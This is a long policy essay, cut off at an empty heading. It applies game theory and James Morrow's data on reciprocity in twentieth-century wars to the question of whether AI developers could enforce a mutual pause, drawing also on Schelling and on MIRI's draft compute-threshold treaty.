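# Whether the conditions for reciprocal restraint in war hold for frontier AI development

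## Reciprocal restraint and the conditions it depends on

The laws of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, limit what armies may do to each other and to civilians during a war. Most of these rules are in treaties, chiefly the Hague Conventions, the first of which date from 1899, and the Geneva Conventions. They forbid states to kill soldiers who have surrendered or to target civilians, and require them to house and feed prisoners. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical weapons. A separate body of law governs whether a state has the right to go to war.

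States keep rules of war partly out of reciprocity. A state observes a limit because its enemy does, and answers the enemy's violations with violations of its own. Rivals in AI development face a comparable problem. Each might slow down if the other did, but no court could hold either to a promise. Whether reciprocity could restrain them, as it has sometimes restrained armies, depends on conditions that game theory can define fairly exactly.

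### Enemies without a court

The political scientist James Morrow set out the puzzle of restraint in war in draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University. States at war have already turned to force, so neither has a higher sanction to appeal to. Courts do punish violations, but they do so after the war and on the losing side. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. A military commission convicted Colonel Yoshinao Sato and 24 other officers in December 1948, but no commission could have reached them while Japan was still fighting.

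That leaves enforcement to the enemy. Morrow models the laws of war as a prewar agreement not to use certain methods of fighting. Either side can break it at any time, and once one does, both can use every banned method. Such an agreement can hold if each side expects to lose more from the other's violations than it would gain from its own. Prisoners are the clearest example, because each army holds some of the other's soldiers, and a government that starves its captives puts its own captured soldiers at risk.

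The threat of retaliation matters only in some cases. Sometimes a violation would do both sides more harm than good, and they would hold back without any agreement. Sometimes only one side profits from dropping the limit. In the World Wars, submarine warfare helped one side win battles and offered the other little, so the threat to reply in kind was weak. Reciprocity matters in the remaining cases, where each side would gain from its own violations but would lose more from the enemy's. The law professor Eric Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a short notice of Morrow's later book, concludes that governments follow the law when it serves them, and that it serves them mainly because retaliation would outweigh any temporary gain from cheating. The twentieth-century record is accordingly mixed. By Morrow's summary, states generally kept the treaties on gas, generally failed to spare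 civilians, and kept the rules on prisoners in some wars and not in others.

### Restraint between AI developers

In AI, the parties would be the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, or their governments, in practice the United States and China. Under mutual restraint, each party would slow or pause capability development on condition that the others did the same. They would hold back from training stronger models, and perhaps also from using existing models to automate AI research, while continuing work on safety. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the case for this after an open letter of July 2026 asked the US government to help build the means of pacing AI development. The worry is that companies are close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than both the defences against AI-assisted cyber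 and biological attacks and the companies' ability to control their own models. IFP finds empirical support for the trend towards automation, but much less certainty about how much it would speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. Restraint would be mutual because a developer that stops alone gives its lead to a rival whose models are also dangerous.

### The prisoner's dilemma and two ways of retaliating

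Game theorists describe situations of this kind with the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If neither confesses, both get a token sentence on a firearms charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

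Two rivals who have agreed on a limit each face four possible payoffs. A side gets C when both keep the limit, T when it alone violates it, R when both violate it, and S when it alone keeps it. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when T > C > R > S. The numbers below are those the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard, and each entry is the payoff to the side choosing the row.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival violates it |
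|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | C = 3 | S = 0 |
| Violate it | T = 5 | R = 1 |

(Anyone who goes on to the encyclopedia should know that R there means the reward for mutual cooperation, and P the result of mutual violation.)

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the letters the same way for a pause between two AI powers, with R as an open race. Gan bases the payoffs on each country's chance of escaping catastrophe, its share of strategic control and its development costs. A country that secretly advances while the other waits takes all the control. If both race, they divide control, bear the costs of racing, and face at least as high a risk of catastrophe as when one advances secretly. Gan values a mutual pause at 2.5 for each country, a successful secret advance at 3.2, a race at 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances at 0.6. These payoffs have the order of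 a prisoner's dilemma, but Gan chose them as illustrations and did not estimate them.

If the rivals meet only once, each violates, but if they meet repeatedly, each has something to lose, because what it does now can affect what the other does later. The best-known strategy for exploiting this is tit-for-tat, which Axelrod (2000) defines as cooperating first and then copying the other side's latest move. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a second tournament with 63 entrants. Its reputation has since declined somewhat. In a tournament held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, which closely followed the original design, it came fourteenth out of fifty. It also copes badly with mistakes. If two players use it and each occasionally makes a wrong move, a single mistake starts a long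 exchange of retaliation. Over a long game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their average payoff falls to that of players choosing at random. With the payoffs in the table, that is 2.25 instead of the 3 they would get without mistakes.

The grim trigger is harsher than tit-for-tat. A player keeps the limit until the other side violates it once, then violates it forever. This policy is crude because it leaves no way to restore restraint after an accidental violation, but it is a useful benchmark for deterrence. A player can always secure at least R by violating in every round, so no reply in kind can hurt it more than permanent mutual violation does. If the grim trigger cannot deter a violation, tit-for-tat cannot either. Morrow's wartime agreement, in which one breach frees both sides from every restriction, is close to the grim trigger.

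### How long a violation can stay hidden

Real violators do not announce their violations, so whether restraint remains worthwhile depends on how long a violation can go unnoticed. With time measured in months, let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a side gives to a payoff next month compared with the same payoff now. The arithmetic is the same whether δ reflects impatience or the chance that the contest will still be going on next month.

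A side that keeps the limit forever, against a rival that does the same, gets C every month. The total value of these payoffs is C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1−δ).

Now suppose it violates in secret. The rival learns of this after L months, the detection delay, and responds with the grim trigger. The violator gets T for L months and R in every month after that, a stream worth

[(1−δ^L)T + δ^L·R]/(1−δ).

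Both streams have the same divisor, which drops out. Restraint therefore holds if

(1−δ^L)T + δ^L·R ≤ C.

The left side is an average of the violator's good months and its bad ones, and a longer delay shifts the weight towards the good ones. Rearranged, the condition is

δ^L ≥ (T−C)/(T−R).

On the right stands the monthly gain from undetected cheating, divided by the monthly loss that follows when the rival finds out.

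With T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1 the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. Take δ = 0.95 a month, which means that a payoff a year away counts for a little over half. Then 0.95 to the thirteenth power is about 0.51 and to the fourteenth about 0.49, so restraint survives a detection delay of up to 13 months. If the prize for violating alone rises to T = 10, the right side becomes 7/9 and restraint survives a delay of only 4 months. Doubling the prize cuts the tolerable delay by more than two thirds. The future matters just as much:

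| Weight on next month (δ) | Longest tolerable delay, T = 5 | Longest tolerable delay, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 0.95 | 13 months | 4 months |
| 0.99 | 68 months | 25 months |

These figures illustrate the condition and don't measure any actual war or AI programme. They show that the requirements trade off against one another. Whether inspectors could find a secret training run fast enough depends on what a rival would gain from it and how long the rivals expect to go on dealing with each other.

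L is the time the victim needs to detect a violation and organise its response. T stands for the gain from one violation, and δ for repetition. The effect of L also appears in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which uses a quite different economic model where two firms vary their development speed continuously under a shared risk of disaster. When each firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

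S is not in the inequality, but it helps determine whether the threat of retaliation is credible. After discovering a violation, the victim can keep waiting and get S, or retaliate and get R. If it preferred to wait, the violator would have nothing to fear. The threat is credible only because R is greater than S, which in Gan's version means that the control a country regains by restarting development outweighs the extra cost and danger of a race.

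This all assumes that both sides interpret the rule the same way. L is measured from the first violation, so two governments that disagree about what counts as a violation will also disagree about whether L has started. In April 1982 Britain declared an exclusion zone of 200 miles around the Falkland Islands and announced that it might attack Argentine warships inside it. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone, killing 321 men. Many people felt that Britain had cheated, but no treaty obliged Britain to create an area where enemy ships would be safe, and the legal scholar Howard Levie, whom Morrow cites, judged the attack lawful. A government following the grim trigger would have had to decide whether to treat the sinking as a violation.

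A shared reading also matters for whether restraint begins. The inequality shows when restraint can last but not whether it will start, because two sides that both violate in every round also have no reason to change course alone. Each side has to expect the other to hold back. Game theorists call this shared expectation a common conjecture, and in Morrow's account ratified treaties matter largely because they create one publicly before fighting starts.

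### Where the arithmetic may fail for AI

The derivation treats each month's payoff separately, so on discovery the violator drops to the same R it would have had if nobody had ever pulled ahead. This is a tolerable description of some wartime violations. Morrow notes, for example, that the battlefield advantage won by using gas could be fleeting.

AI capability accumulates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's capability is the sum of all its past development, and its profits at every later date rise with it, so a secret spurt keeps raising the firm's profits after the rival has found out. Suppose T, C and δ in the inequality stay at 5, 3 and 0.95, but the violator keeps enough of its head start to earn 2 a month after discovery instead of 1. The tolerable delay then falls from 13 months to 7. If the head start raised that payoff to 3, the violator would earn as much after discovery as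 it would have by keeping the agreement, and even a one-month delay would be too long.

The derivation also assumes that the victim can still respond to a violation. Gan drops this assumption by giving each side a response window, the time it has to respond before the violator secures its advantage. If the violation is detected within the window, both countries return to the race payoff R. Once the window closes, the violator keeps T. Since T is greater than C, no amount of patience makes restraint the better choice for a country confident that it can stay undetected until then. How realistic this is depends on whether a lead in AI would be decisive, and Gan acknowledges assuming that being overtaken means losing the strategic position. In the main numerical example, a follower that overtakes a paused leader still reaches the final milestone second.

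The same assumption can fail in war. Morrow points out that a side that wins outright need not fear retaliation from the loser, so it is most tempted to abandon restraint when victory is close.

### Using a weapon and developing one

Much of the difference between the two cases comes from what the limit forbids. Most laws of war restrict things an army can already do, such as shooting its prisoners or releasing gas it has stockpiled. L stays short because a state can obey a limit on use while keeping its means of retaliation ready, and because it usually learns of a violation from the damage.

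A side violates a limit on development by acquiring the capability, which it can do indoors and without harming anyone for months. The side that complied cannot reply in kind, because it never built the capability, and it has to start building after its rival has already begun. Gas warfare in the First World War shows how much this matters even under a limit on use. When Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, Britain and France had no gas of their own and could retaliate in kind only after they had developed it.

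Arms control often falls on the development side of this line, or limits how many weapons a state may possess, and writers on AI agreements have mostly looked to it for precedents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which has detailed technical requirements and procedures for verifying compliance, as perhaps the closest one. Gan also starts from nuclear arms control. The comparison with wartime reciprocity rests on the structure the two problems share. It extends Morrow's reasoning about armies and should not be attributed to him or to other scholars of the laws of war.

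The line between use and development is not perfectly sharp in AI either. IFP suggests that pacing should mean moving computing power and staff from the riskiest kinds of automated AI research to safety work or ordinary applications once that research crosses a set threshold. A company that used an existing model to design the next one would be using one capability and developing another at once. It could use the same chips the next day to answer customers' questions.

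## How reciprocity worked in twentieth-century wars

The fullest evidence on whether enemies match each other's restraint is a dataset that James Morrow compiled with Hyeran Jo and other research assistants. It covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow found that the two sides' conduct was correlated, more strongly when both had ratified the relevant treaty. But the correlation was loose, and some of the apparent reciprocity may have other causes.

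Morrow first published the main results in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), followed by a book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014). The detailed figures here are from the 2009 draft of the book, which Morrow presented at the IILJ seminar. The main findings are the same in all three versions, but individual figures may differ in print.

### What Morrow counted

A state can treat one enemy well and another badly, so Morrow split each war into pairs of states that fought each other. The First World War, with eleven Allies and four Central Powers, gives 44 possible pairs. Morrow dropped those that never met in battle, such as the United States and Bulgaria, and merged armies that fought under one command. Each remaining pair supplies two cases on every issue, such as France's treatment of German prisoners and Germany's treatment of French prisoners.

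Morrow studied nine issues: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners, the wounded, and declarations of war. Reciprocity can't apply to a declaration of war because it happens only once, so Morrow analysed declarations separately and used the other eight issues for the main results.

The coders worked mostly from histories written decades after the events. They scored each side from 1 to 4 for the magnitude of its violations and again for their frequency. Morrow multiplied the two scores and sorted the results into four levels. In 947 cases the coding rested on evidence about the side in question:

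| Compliance | What it means | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No reported violations | 385 | 41% |
| High | Only minor violations, or rare major ones | 306 | 32% |
| Low | Major violations common, but the rule not ignored | 195 | 21% |
| None | Many major violations, on a massive scale | 61 | 6% |

The label "high" is generous, because in 266 of those 306 cases the side did commit major violations, though not often. With the two lower levels included, major violations occurred in 522 of the 947 cases, or 55%.

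### How closely enemies matched each other

Morrow compared the two sides' compliance in 1,066 cases, including some where the coders had evidence about only one side and gave the other a standard score. The two sides were at the same level of compliance in 580 cases and differed by more than one level in only 76, or about 7%.

That figure overstates how closely the two sides' conduct matched, because there are only four levels and most cases fall in the top two. With the same totals, about 78% of cases would have been within one level even if the two sides' conduct had been unrelated. Exact matches are a better guide. They made up 54% of cases, against about 33% expected by chance. Matching was poorest when one side ignored the rule altogether. In the 60 cases where a side faced such an enemy, it also ignored the rule in 12, and its compliance stayed high or full in 24.

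A strong correlation alone wouldn't prove that one side's conduct influenced the other's, since a brutal war may make both behave worse. Morrow's regressions therefore control for the intensity of the fighting, the balance of power, who started the war, who lost it, and whether the state was a democracy. Even with these controls, an ordinary regression overstates each side's effect on the other if influence runs both ways, with Britain's conduct depending on Germany's, for example, and Germany's on Britain's.

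Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, a technical supplement to the draft, dealt with this by running two kinds of analysis. The first, an ordered probit (a regression for outcomes that fall into ranked levels), used the enemy's actual conduct and so had the upward bias. The second used instrumental variables, replacing the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction from other variables in the dataset. In all twelve versions of the second analysis, worse conduct by one side had a statistically significant association with worse conduct by the other.

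This is good but not conclusive evidence that the result isn't just an artefact of two-way influence. The method works only if the variables used for the prediction affect a side's conduct solely through its enemy's conduct, which is hard to guarantee in a war. Morrow also had so few suitable variables that each analysis could test only one measure of reciprocity.

### What ratification added

Morrow estimates that responses to violations were 28 to 162% stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than in other cases. The strength of a response is how much a side's average conduct worsens as its enemy's goes from high compliance to none. The range is wide because it combines two comparisons, which an endnote in the draft separates. Compared with wars in which neither side had ratified, responses were 26% stronger for democracies and 43% stronger for other states (the 28 in the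 main text is apparently a slip). Compared with cases in which only the responding side had ratified, they were 162% and 117% stronger, respectively. In the instrumental-variable analyses, joint ratification roughly doubled the response.

During the Second World War, Germany and the Western powers had ratified the convention on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's *Order within Anarchy*, the law professor Adam Chilton reports that about 100,000 Western prisoners died in German camps, or 4%, compared with over 3 million Soviet prisoners, or 57%. Ratification alone can hardly explain such a large gap. Morrow also records that the Soviet Union offered to follow the older Hague rules on prisoners, which would have allowed some reciprocity without ratification, but Hitler refused.

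In the raw totals, full compliance was almost as common without joint ratification (39% of cases) as with it (42%). Raw figures can also overstate the effect of ratification. On the four issues where individual soldiers have least scope to act alone (gas, ceasefires, bombing and conduct at sea), Morrow found that both enemies complied fully in 57% of pairs with joint ratification, but in only 37% of pairs where neither had ratified. But all 80 bombing pairs are in the second group, because no state has ever ratified a treaty on aerial bombing. Without them, both sides complied fully in 24 of the 39 remaining pairs, or 62%, and the apparent benefit of ratification disappears.

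The regressions are better evidence here because they compare similar issues with each other. When Morrow reran them without the bombing cases, joint ratification was still associated with fewer violations.

Pairs in which only one side had ratified had the worst combined conduct, and the two sides' conduct matched least closely. Democracies that had ratified behaved better than those that had not, but Morrow found no such effect for other states. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all, partly because they carried out most of the century's big bombing campaigns.

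Valentino, Huth and Croco's *Covenants Without the Sword* (2011) analysed all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians, even when both sides were parties to the treaty. This conflicts less with Morrow's results than it appears to, because Morrow's estimate is an average over eight issues, and restraint failed most badly on the protection of civilians. But the average shouldn't be assumed to hold for any particular rule.

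It is unsettled whether the legal clarity of a violation affects how states respond. Posner thinks that unclear rules can break down cooperation that would benefit both sides, and Morrow expected states to respond more strongly to clear violations. In one passage of the 2009 draft, Morrow reports that clarity has little real effect, and in another that states do respond more strongly to clear violations. The supplementary tables support something in between. Without joint ratification, the estimated response to a definite violation by a government was more than four times as strong as to a disputed one. Under joint ratification the pattern reversed slightly, but there were only 10 disputed cases, and Morrow advises putting little weight on them. The draft's data therefore cannot settle the question for states that have both ratified. Whether clarity matters is one of seven questions that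 Morrow set out to test in the published book, *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* (2014).

### Why gas had the best record and civilians the worst

The issue at stake made a bigger difference to compliance than anything else Morrow measured. The combined score in this table is the sum of the two sides' levels, so 2 means full compliance by both and 8 means none by either.

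| Issue | Pairs of enemies | Pairs with any violation | Combined score | Who is able to commit a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 2.49 | Only troops issued with the weapons |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 3.29 | Local commanders |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 60 | 3.39 | Air crews |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 3.56 | Ships' captains |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 4.18 | Any soldier |
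| The wounded | 59 | 57 | 4.24 | Any soldier |
| Prisoners | 85 | 79 | 4.64 | Any soldier |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 5.09 | Any soldier |

The last column gives Morrow's explanation. A soldier can't use gas unless a commander hands it out, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner or a villager. The more people can break a rule, the more often someone breaks it against orders, and the harder it is for the enemy to know whether the government intended the violation. Civilians are also less able than soldiers to retaliate.

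The coding rules exaggerate the contrast somewhat. When the coders had no information about how a side treated prisoners, civilians or the wounded, they assumed a few violations, reasoning that even disciplined armies commit some. For gas, they assumed a side had complied if the specialist histories reported no use. They treated every state as able to make such weapons, whether or not it had any, so a country that had never thought of using gas counts as having kept the rule. This also affects the evidence for reciprocity, because 79 of the 135 pairs in which both sides fully complied concern chemical and biological weapons.

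### When violations came, and from whom

Morrow's model predicts that states will usually violate the laws of war early, because a state that expects to gain from a violation has no reason to wait. It also predicts that when the first violation comes late, it will usually come from the side close to winning, which can use the violation to force a surrender. The more common view is that late violations are desperate acts by the losing side.

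To test this, Morrow dated each side's first violation on each issue, where the sources allowed, and used survival analysis to estimate how the risk of a first violation changed over the course of a war. The daily risk was highest at the start. It fell by more than a third in the first ten days and by more than half within a month, and after a year it was an eighth of its initial level. Because even small daily risks add up, the estimated chance that a side had committed a violation on a given issue rose from about 15% after one month to over 30% after six months and over 50% after two years. The median war lasted 237 days.

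First violations tended to come early, but that doesn't by itself show that governments were seizing an advantage. The rate of first violations would also fall if states differed in how willing they were to break rules, because the least scrupulous would break them first and drop out of the count, leaving a more restrained group.

Better support comes from 17 cases in which a side was statistically likely to keep a rule but broke it early, before its enemy did, and committed serious and common violations. Morrow judged that in at least 11 of these cases, the violation favoured that side even if the enemy replied in kind. For example, France seized German merchant ships in August 1914. Germany could do little in return because the British navy had shut the German fleet in harbour. Within a month, Germany had lost almost two thirds of its merchant shipping to seizure or to internment in neutral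 ports. However, Morrow made these judgements knowing who had broken the rule and how the war went, which makes it easier to find an advantage.

The prediction about late violations failed. Morrow found nine cases in which the first serious violation on an issue came after at least a year of war. None of the violators was clearly winning. Two had the upper hand, five were in an even fight, one was doing badly and one, Serbia, had clearly lost. Serbia's retreating army forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march across the Albanian mountains as winter approached. The two with the upper hand, Turkey against Britain and Germany against Italy, had only just taken their first large groups of prisoners from those enemies, so opportunity may explain their timing better than strategy does. Nine cases are too few to establish much, but they support neither Morrow's prediction nor the theory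 that losing states commit violations out of desperation.

After one side's first violation, the other side usually committed one soon afterwards. The estimated chance of this was over 40% the next day, about 83% within five days and 95% within a month. "Vengeance is swift in the laws of war," Morrow writes. But some of these violations may not have been vengeance. A battle that gives one army its first prisoners often gives the other army some too, and both may start killing them in the same week without either retaliating. Morrow acknowledges that the dates don't show how large a response was or whether the side meant it as retaliation.

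### Why it was not tit-for-tat

Morrow concluded that "reciprocity on the laws of war is not a tit-for-tat process," because states in these wars answered violations with violations, but rarely on the same scale.

Part of the trouble is that soldiers sometimes commit violations their government did not order. When a soldier shoots a man who is trying to surrender, the other side has to guess whether it was policy. If it retaliates for what was one man's crime, the first government sees an unprovoked atrocity and may retaliate in turn. Morrow found that states responded to individual crimes about as strongly as to deliberate policy, and if anything more strongly. Morrow suggests that retaliation can push a government to discipline its troops, but comes too late to change a policy it has already chosen. The worst conduct still came from policy. Compliance was low or absent in 58% of the cases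 where the state had ordered or probably ordered the violations, and in 33% of those where individuals had acted on their own.

In other cases the victim could not respond in kind. There were 16 pairs in which one side complied fully while the other's compliance was low or absent. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to answer Italian bombing in 1935, and North Korea could not bomb its enemies' cities as they bombed its own. Morrow counts only about seven cases in which a state had the means to respond and held back anyway, mostly in the treatment of the wounded. United Nations forces in Korea complied fully on this issue against both North Korea and China, although neither reciprocated.

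Sometimes retaliation would have been pointless. During the First World War, Turkey committed atrocities against its Armenian civilians. Russia wanted to protect the Armenians and was recruiting soldiers among them, but attacking other civilians would not have helped them.

A state that can't reply in kind could in principle retaliate on another issue, for instance by mistreating prisoners because the enemy has bombed its cities. Morrow tested whether unusually bad conduct by one side on one issue went with unusually bad conduct by its enemy on a different one. Of 28 correlations, five were statistically significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five were in the opposite direction from what retaliation would produce. The draft treats this as weak evidence that the laws of war contain "firewalls", which stop a breakdown on one issue from spreading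 to others. The index of Morrow's published book has an entry for the "lack of statistical evidence" for firewalls. The test can support only the narrower claim that retaliation across issues was not a regular practice, though individual governments may still have tried it.

### What the data cannot show

A direct test of reciprocity would need a dated list of violations and responses. Morrow explains that such lists exist for at most a few cases, because people who commit atrocities tend to hide them and their enemies tend to invent others. Each score therefore sums up a side's conduct over a whole war. France used gas rarely at first and heavily from the Battle of Verdun in 1916 onwards, and its score reflects the later period. Two armies with the same score may have answered each other's violations in kind, or may have behaved badly at different times for unrelated reasons. The dates of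 first violations help show only how the exchange began.

The evidence is also thin for some of the smaller wars, where a score may rest on a single sentence in a history book. The pattern held in the main regressions whether Morrow counted all cases equally, gave more weight to the better-documented ones, or left out every case in which one side had a standard score. This makes it less likely that careless coding produced the pattern, but these checks can't correct for atrocities that nobody recorded.

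Restraint is even harder to interpret. When both sides keep a rule, each may be afraid of retaliation, or neither may have wanted to break it. Morrow admits that one can't distinguish these cases from the data, so nobody can use the data to calculate how often reciprocity worked. Joint ratification is similarly ambiguous, because the states that ratify a treaty may be those that already intended to keep it. If so, ratification reveals their intentions but does little to change them. Morrow's own view is close to this, and Chilton concludes that pressing reluctant states to ratify would make ratification less informative.

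Chilton praises the book's method but finds its tests hard to follow, even for readers trained in statistics. Morrow derives seven hypotheses from the theory, then asks six questions in the general chapter on the data and five in the technical one, and the lists don't quite correspond. Running many analyses and reporting only a selection also carries some risk. Morrow (2014) acknowledges this in *Statistical Gore* ("my statistical trash can is hardly empty") and says that many of the unreported analyses are on a website.

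Chilton also questions whether the findings will hold for future wars. Almost every state has now ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so ratification no longer shows which states are willing to comply. Most wars today are also civil wars, which the dataset leaves out. Morrow concedes part of this in his book, in a passage on the drawbacks of universal treaties.

Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* avoids some of these problems. It tested whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war, and the results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. The experiment measured voters' views, so it is only indirect evidence of how armies behave.

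### The baseline for AI

The use of gas is a closer parallel to frontier AI than the treatment of prisoners is. Training a frontier model takes a decision by a company's leaders and a lot of hardware, so a government that discovered a forbidden training run would rarely have to wonder whether a junior employee had acted alone. On Morrow's account of the ranking, that should make restraint easier to enforce. But the record on gas looks good partly because the coders counted an absence of reports as compliance. That is reasonable for a weapon that leaves casualties on a battlefield, but much less so for a model that a rival could train in secret.

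Morrow's scale is also too lenient for this purpose. An army that occasionally murders prisoners can still score "high", because the rule still protects most of them. An agreement to pause AI development might not survive a single major violation, if that violation gave one side a lead the other could not close. States at war avoided any major violation in 45% of the evidence-coded cases, including cases in which they had no wish to commit one.

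The results on ratification bear more directly on the United States and China. Enemies could not predict a non-democracy's conduct from its own ratification, but joint ratification was associated with better conduct by both democracies and non-democracies. This is a reason to prefer a mutual commitment to two separate promises, but only a modest one, because much of the effect may come from which states choose to ratify.

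The speed of wartime responses is the figure least likely to apply to AI development, because a developer that has kept to a pause would have to resume training before it could respond.

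## What counts as a violation

Before an army can retaliate in kind for a violation, it must decide that one has happened. If its enemy honestly believes it broke no rule, the enemy will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and may respond with another. Reciprocity therefore requires a limit that both sides interpret the same way, at least in the cases that matter. Only some wartime limits met this condition. Of the limits proposed for AI development, a cap on training compute comes closest to meeting it, but as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models under the same cap each year.

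### "No gas" and "some gas"

The economist Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* why tacit limits tend to be all or nothing. In the Second World War the European powers kept gas off the battlefield without negotiating terms. A rule of "some gas" would have left open how much, where and in what circumstances. The two sides might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and one of these rules might have been fairer. But "no gas" required no guessing, while with a partial rule each side could only guess which one the other had in mind, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit.

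In Korea, too, the warring sides observed the distinction between atomic weapons and all others. Schelling thought a cap on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to keep, because zero is the only size obvious enough to be understood without being stated. Similarly, a country can show that it won't join a ground war by sending no troops, but if it sends some, it can't as easily convince anyone that no more will follow.

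This argument concerns limits that enemies reach with little or no communication. Governments negotiating a treaty can set any numerical limit they like. The restraint on using gas fell between these two cases because the Geneva Protocol already existed. Schelling, in a passage reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, argues that the protocol alone does not explain the restraint. It gave both sides an agreement they could choose to keep, but only the threat of reprisal enforced it.

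### Cylinders at Ypres and a circle around the Falklands

Some limits in war were also ambiguous. In the Hague Declaration of 1899, Germany, France and other states agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Germany maintained that this was lawful because the cylinders were not projectiles.

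The Allies saw a plain violation. Britain released chlorine from its own cylinders at Loos on 25 September 1915. In 1916 both sides were firing gas shells, which the declaration had expressly banned, and in July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas. A clearer text would have taken away Germany's excuse in 1915, though it might not have stopped Germany. The Geneva Protocol closed this gap in 1925 by banning the use of poison gas however an army delivers it, but governments still disagreed about whether it covered tear gas.

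Britain sank the *General Belgrano* outside the 200-mile circle it had declared around the Falklands. But on 23 April 1982 it had also warned Argentina that it would respond to any warship whose approach could threaten British forces in the South Atlantic, which made the cruiser a possible target outside the circle. Anyone could check the circle on a map, while deciding whether a ship was a threat took judgement, and many people judged the sinking by the circle. A government that announces both a clear boundary and a standard that requires judgement should probably expect people to hold it to the boundary.

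### What a disputed line costs

The inequality for repeated restraint can show how much ambiguity matters. Suppose that each month there is a chance q that an honest disagreement leads one side to declare a violation, and that both sides then violate the limit for good, as the grim trigger requires. Either side can count on at least R a month. Keeping the limit adds C − R for every month the agreement survives, and the chance that it survives i months is (1−q)^i. With discounting, the addition is worth

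(C−R)/(1−δ(1−q)).

A secret violator adds T − R a month instead, but for L months at most, which is worth

(T−R)(1−[δ(1−q)]^L)/(1−δ(1−q)).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

[δ(1−q)]^L ≥ (T−C)/(T−R).

This is the earlier condition with δ(1−q) in place of δ, so honest disputes have the same effect as impatience. With T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.95, a 5% monthly chance of a dispute cuts the longest tolerable detection delay from 13 months to 6. The calculation assumes that disputes are equally likely whether or not anyone is cheating.

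A government can avoid false alarms by overlooking doubtful cases, but then its rival can benefit from actions that are not clearly violations. The wartime statistics do not settle whether states respond more strongly to clear violations.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetical operations that computers perform to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, built a draft treaty around it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, distinguish pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns, from the post-training that refines it. They propose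 these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any run above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Other runs above 10^22 operations | Allowed with advance reporting, approved techniques and written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Runs below 10^22 operations | Allowed without oversight |

The version that Scher and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026 keeps the limits of 10^24 and 10^22.

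The numbers are deliberately low, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and the MIRI team counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by the middle of that year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, lists other proposals. Some would reserve development above 10^23 or 10^24 operations for an international institution, and another sets a limit at 2.5 × 10^25. The highest of these limits is 250 times the lowest, and no number is an obvious place to draw the line, as zero is for gas.

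A training run of 9 × 10^23 operations falls just below the main threshold of 10^24 in MIRI's draft, but it is hardly safer than a run of 1.1 × 10^24. Honest parties could also count operations differently. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Under that definition, the operations an old model uses to write training text for a new one seem not to count, though they may contribute a good deal to the new model.

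The limit on post-training has a similar problem. The articles cap post-training runs in general at 10^23 operations, but according to the commentary, the cap is meant for models that predate the agreement. A company might pre-train a new model with 5 × 10^23 operations and post-train it with 2 × 10^23. The company could believe it had complied, based on the commentary, while a rival government relying on the articles saw a violation. An annex could settle this question, but the example shows that even a numerical rule can easily be read in two ways.

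The draft is clearer than the rules at Ypres in one respect, because it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The other parties therefore don't have to prove a motive.

### How a fixed limit drifts

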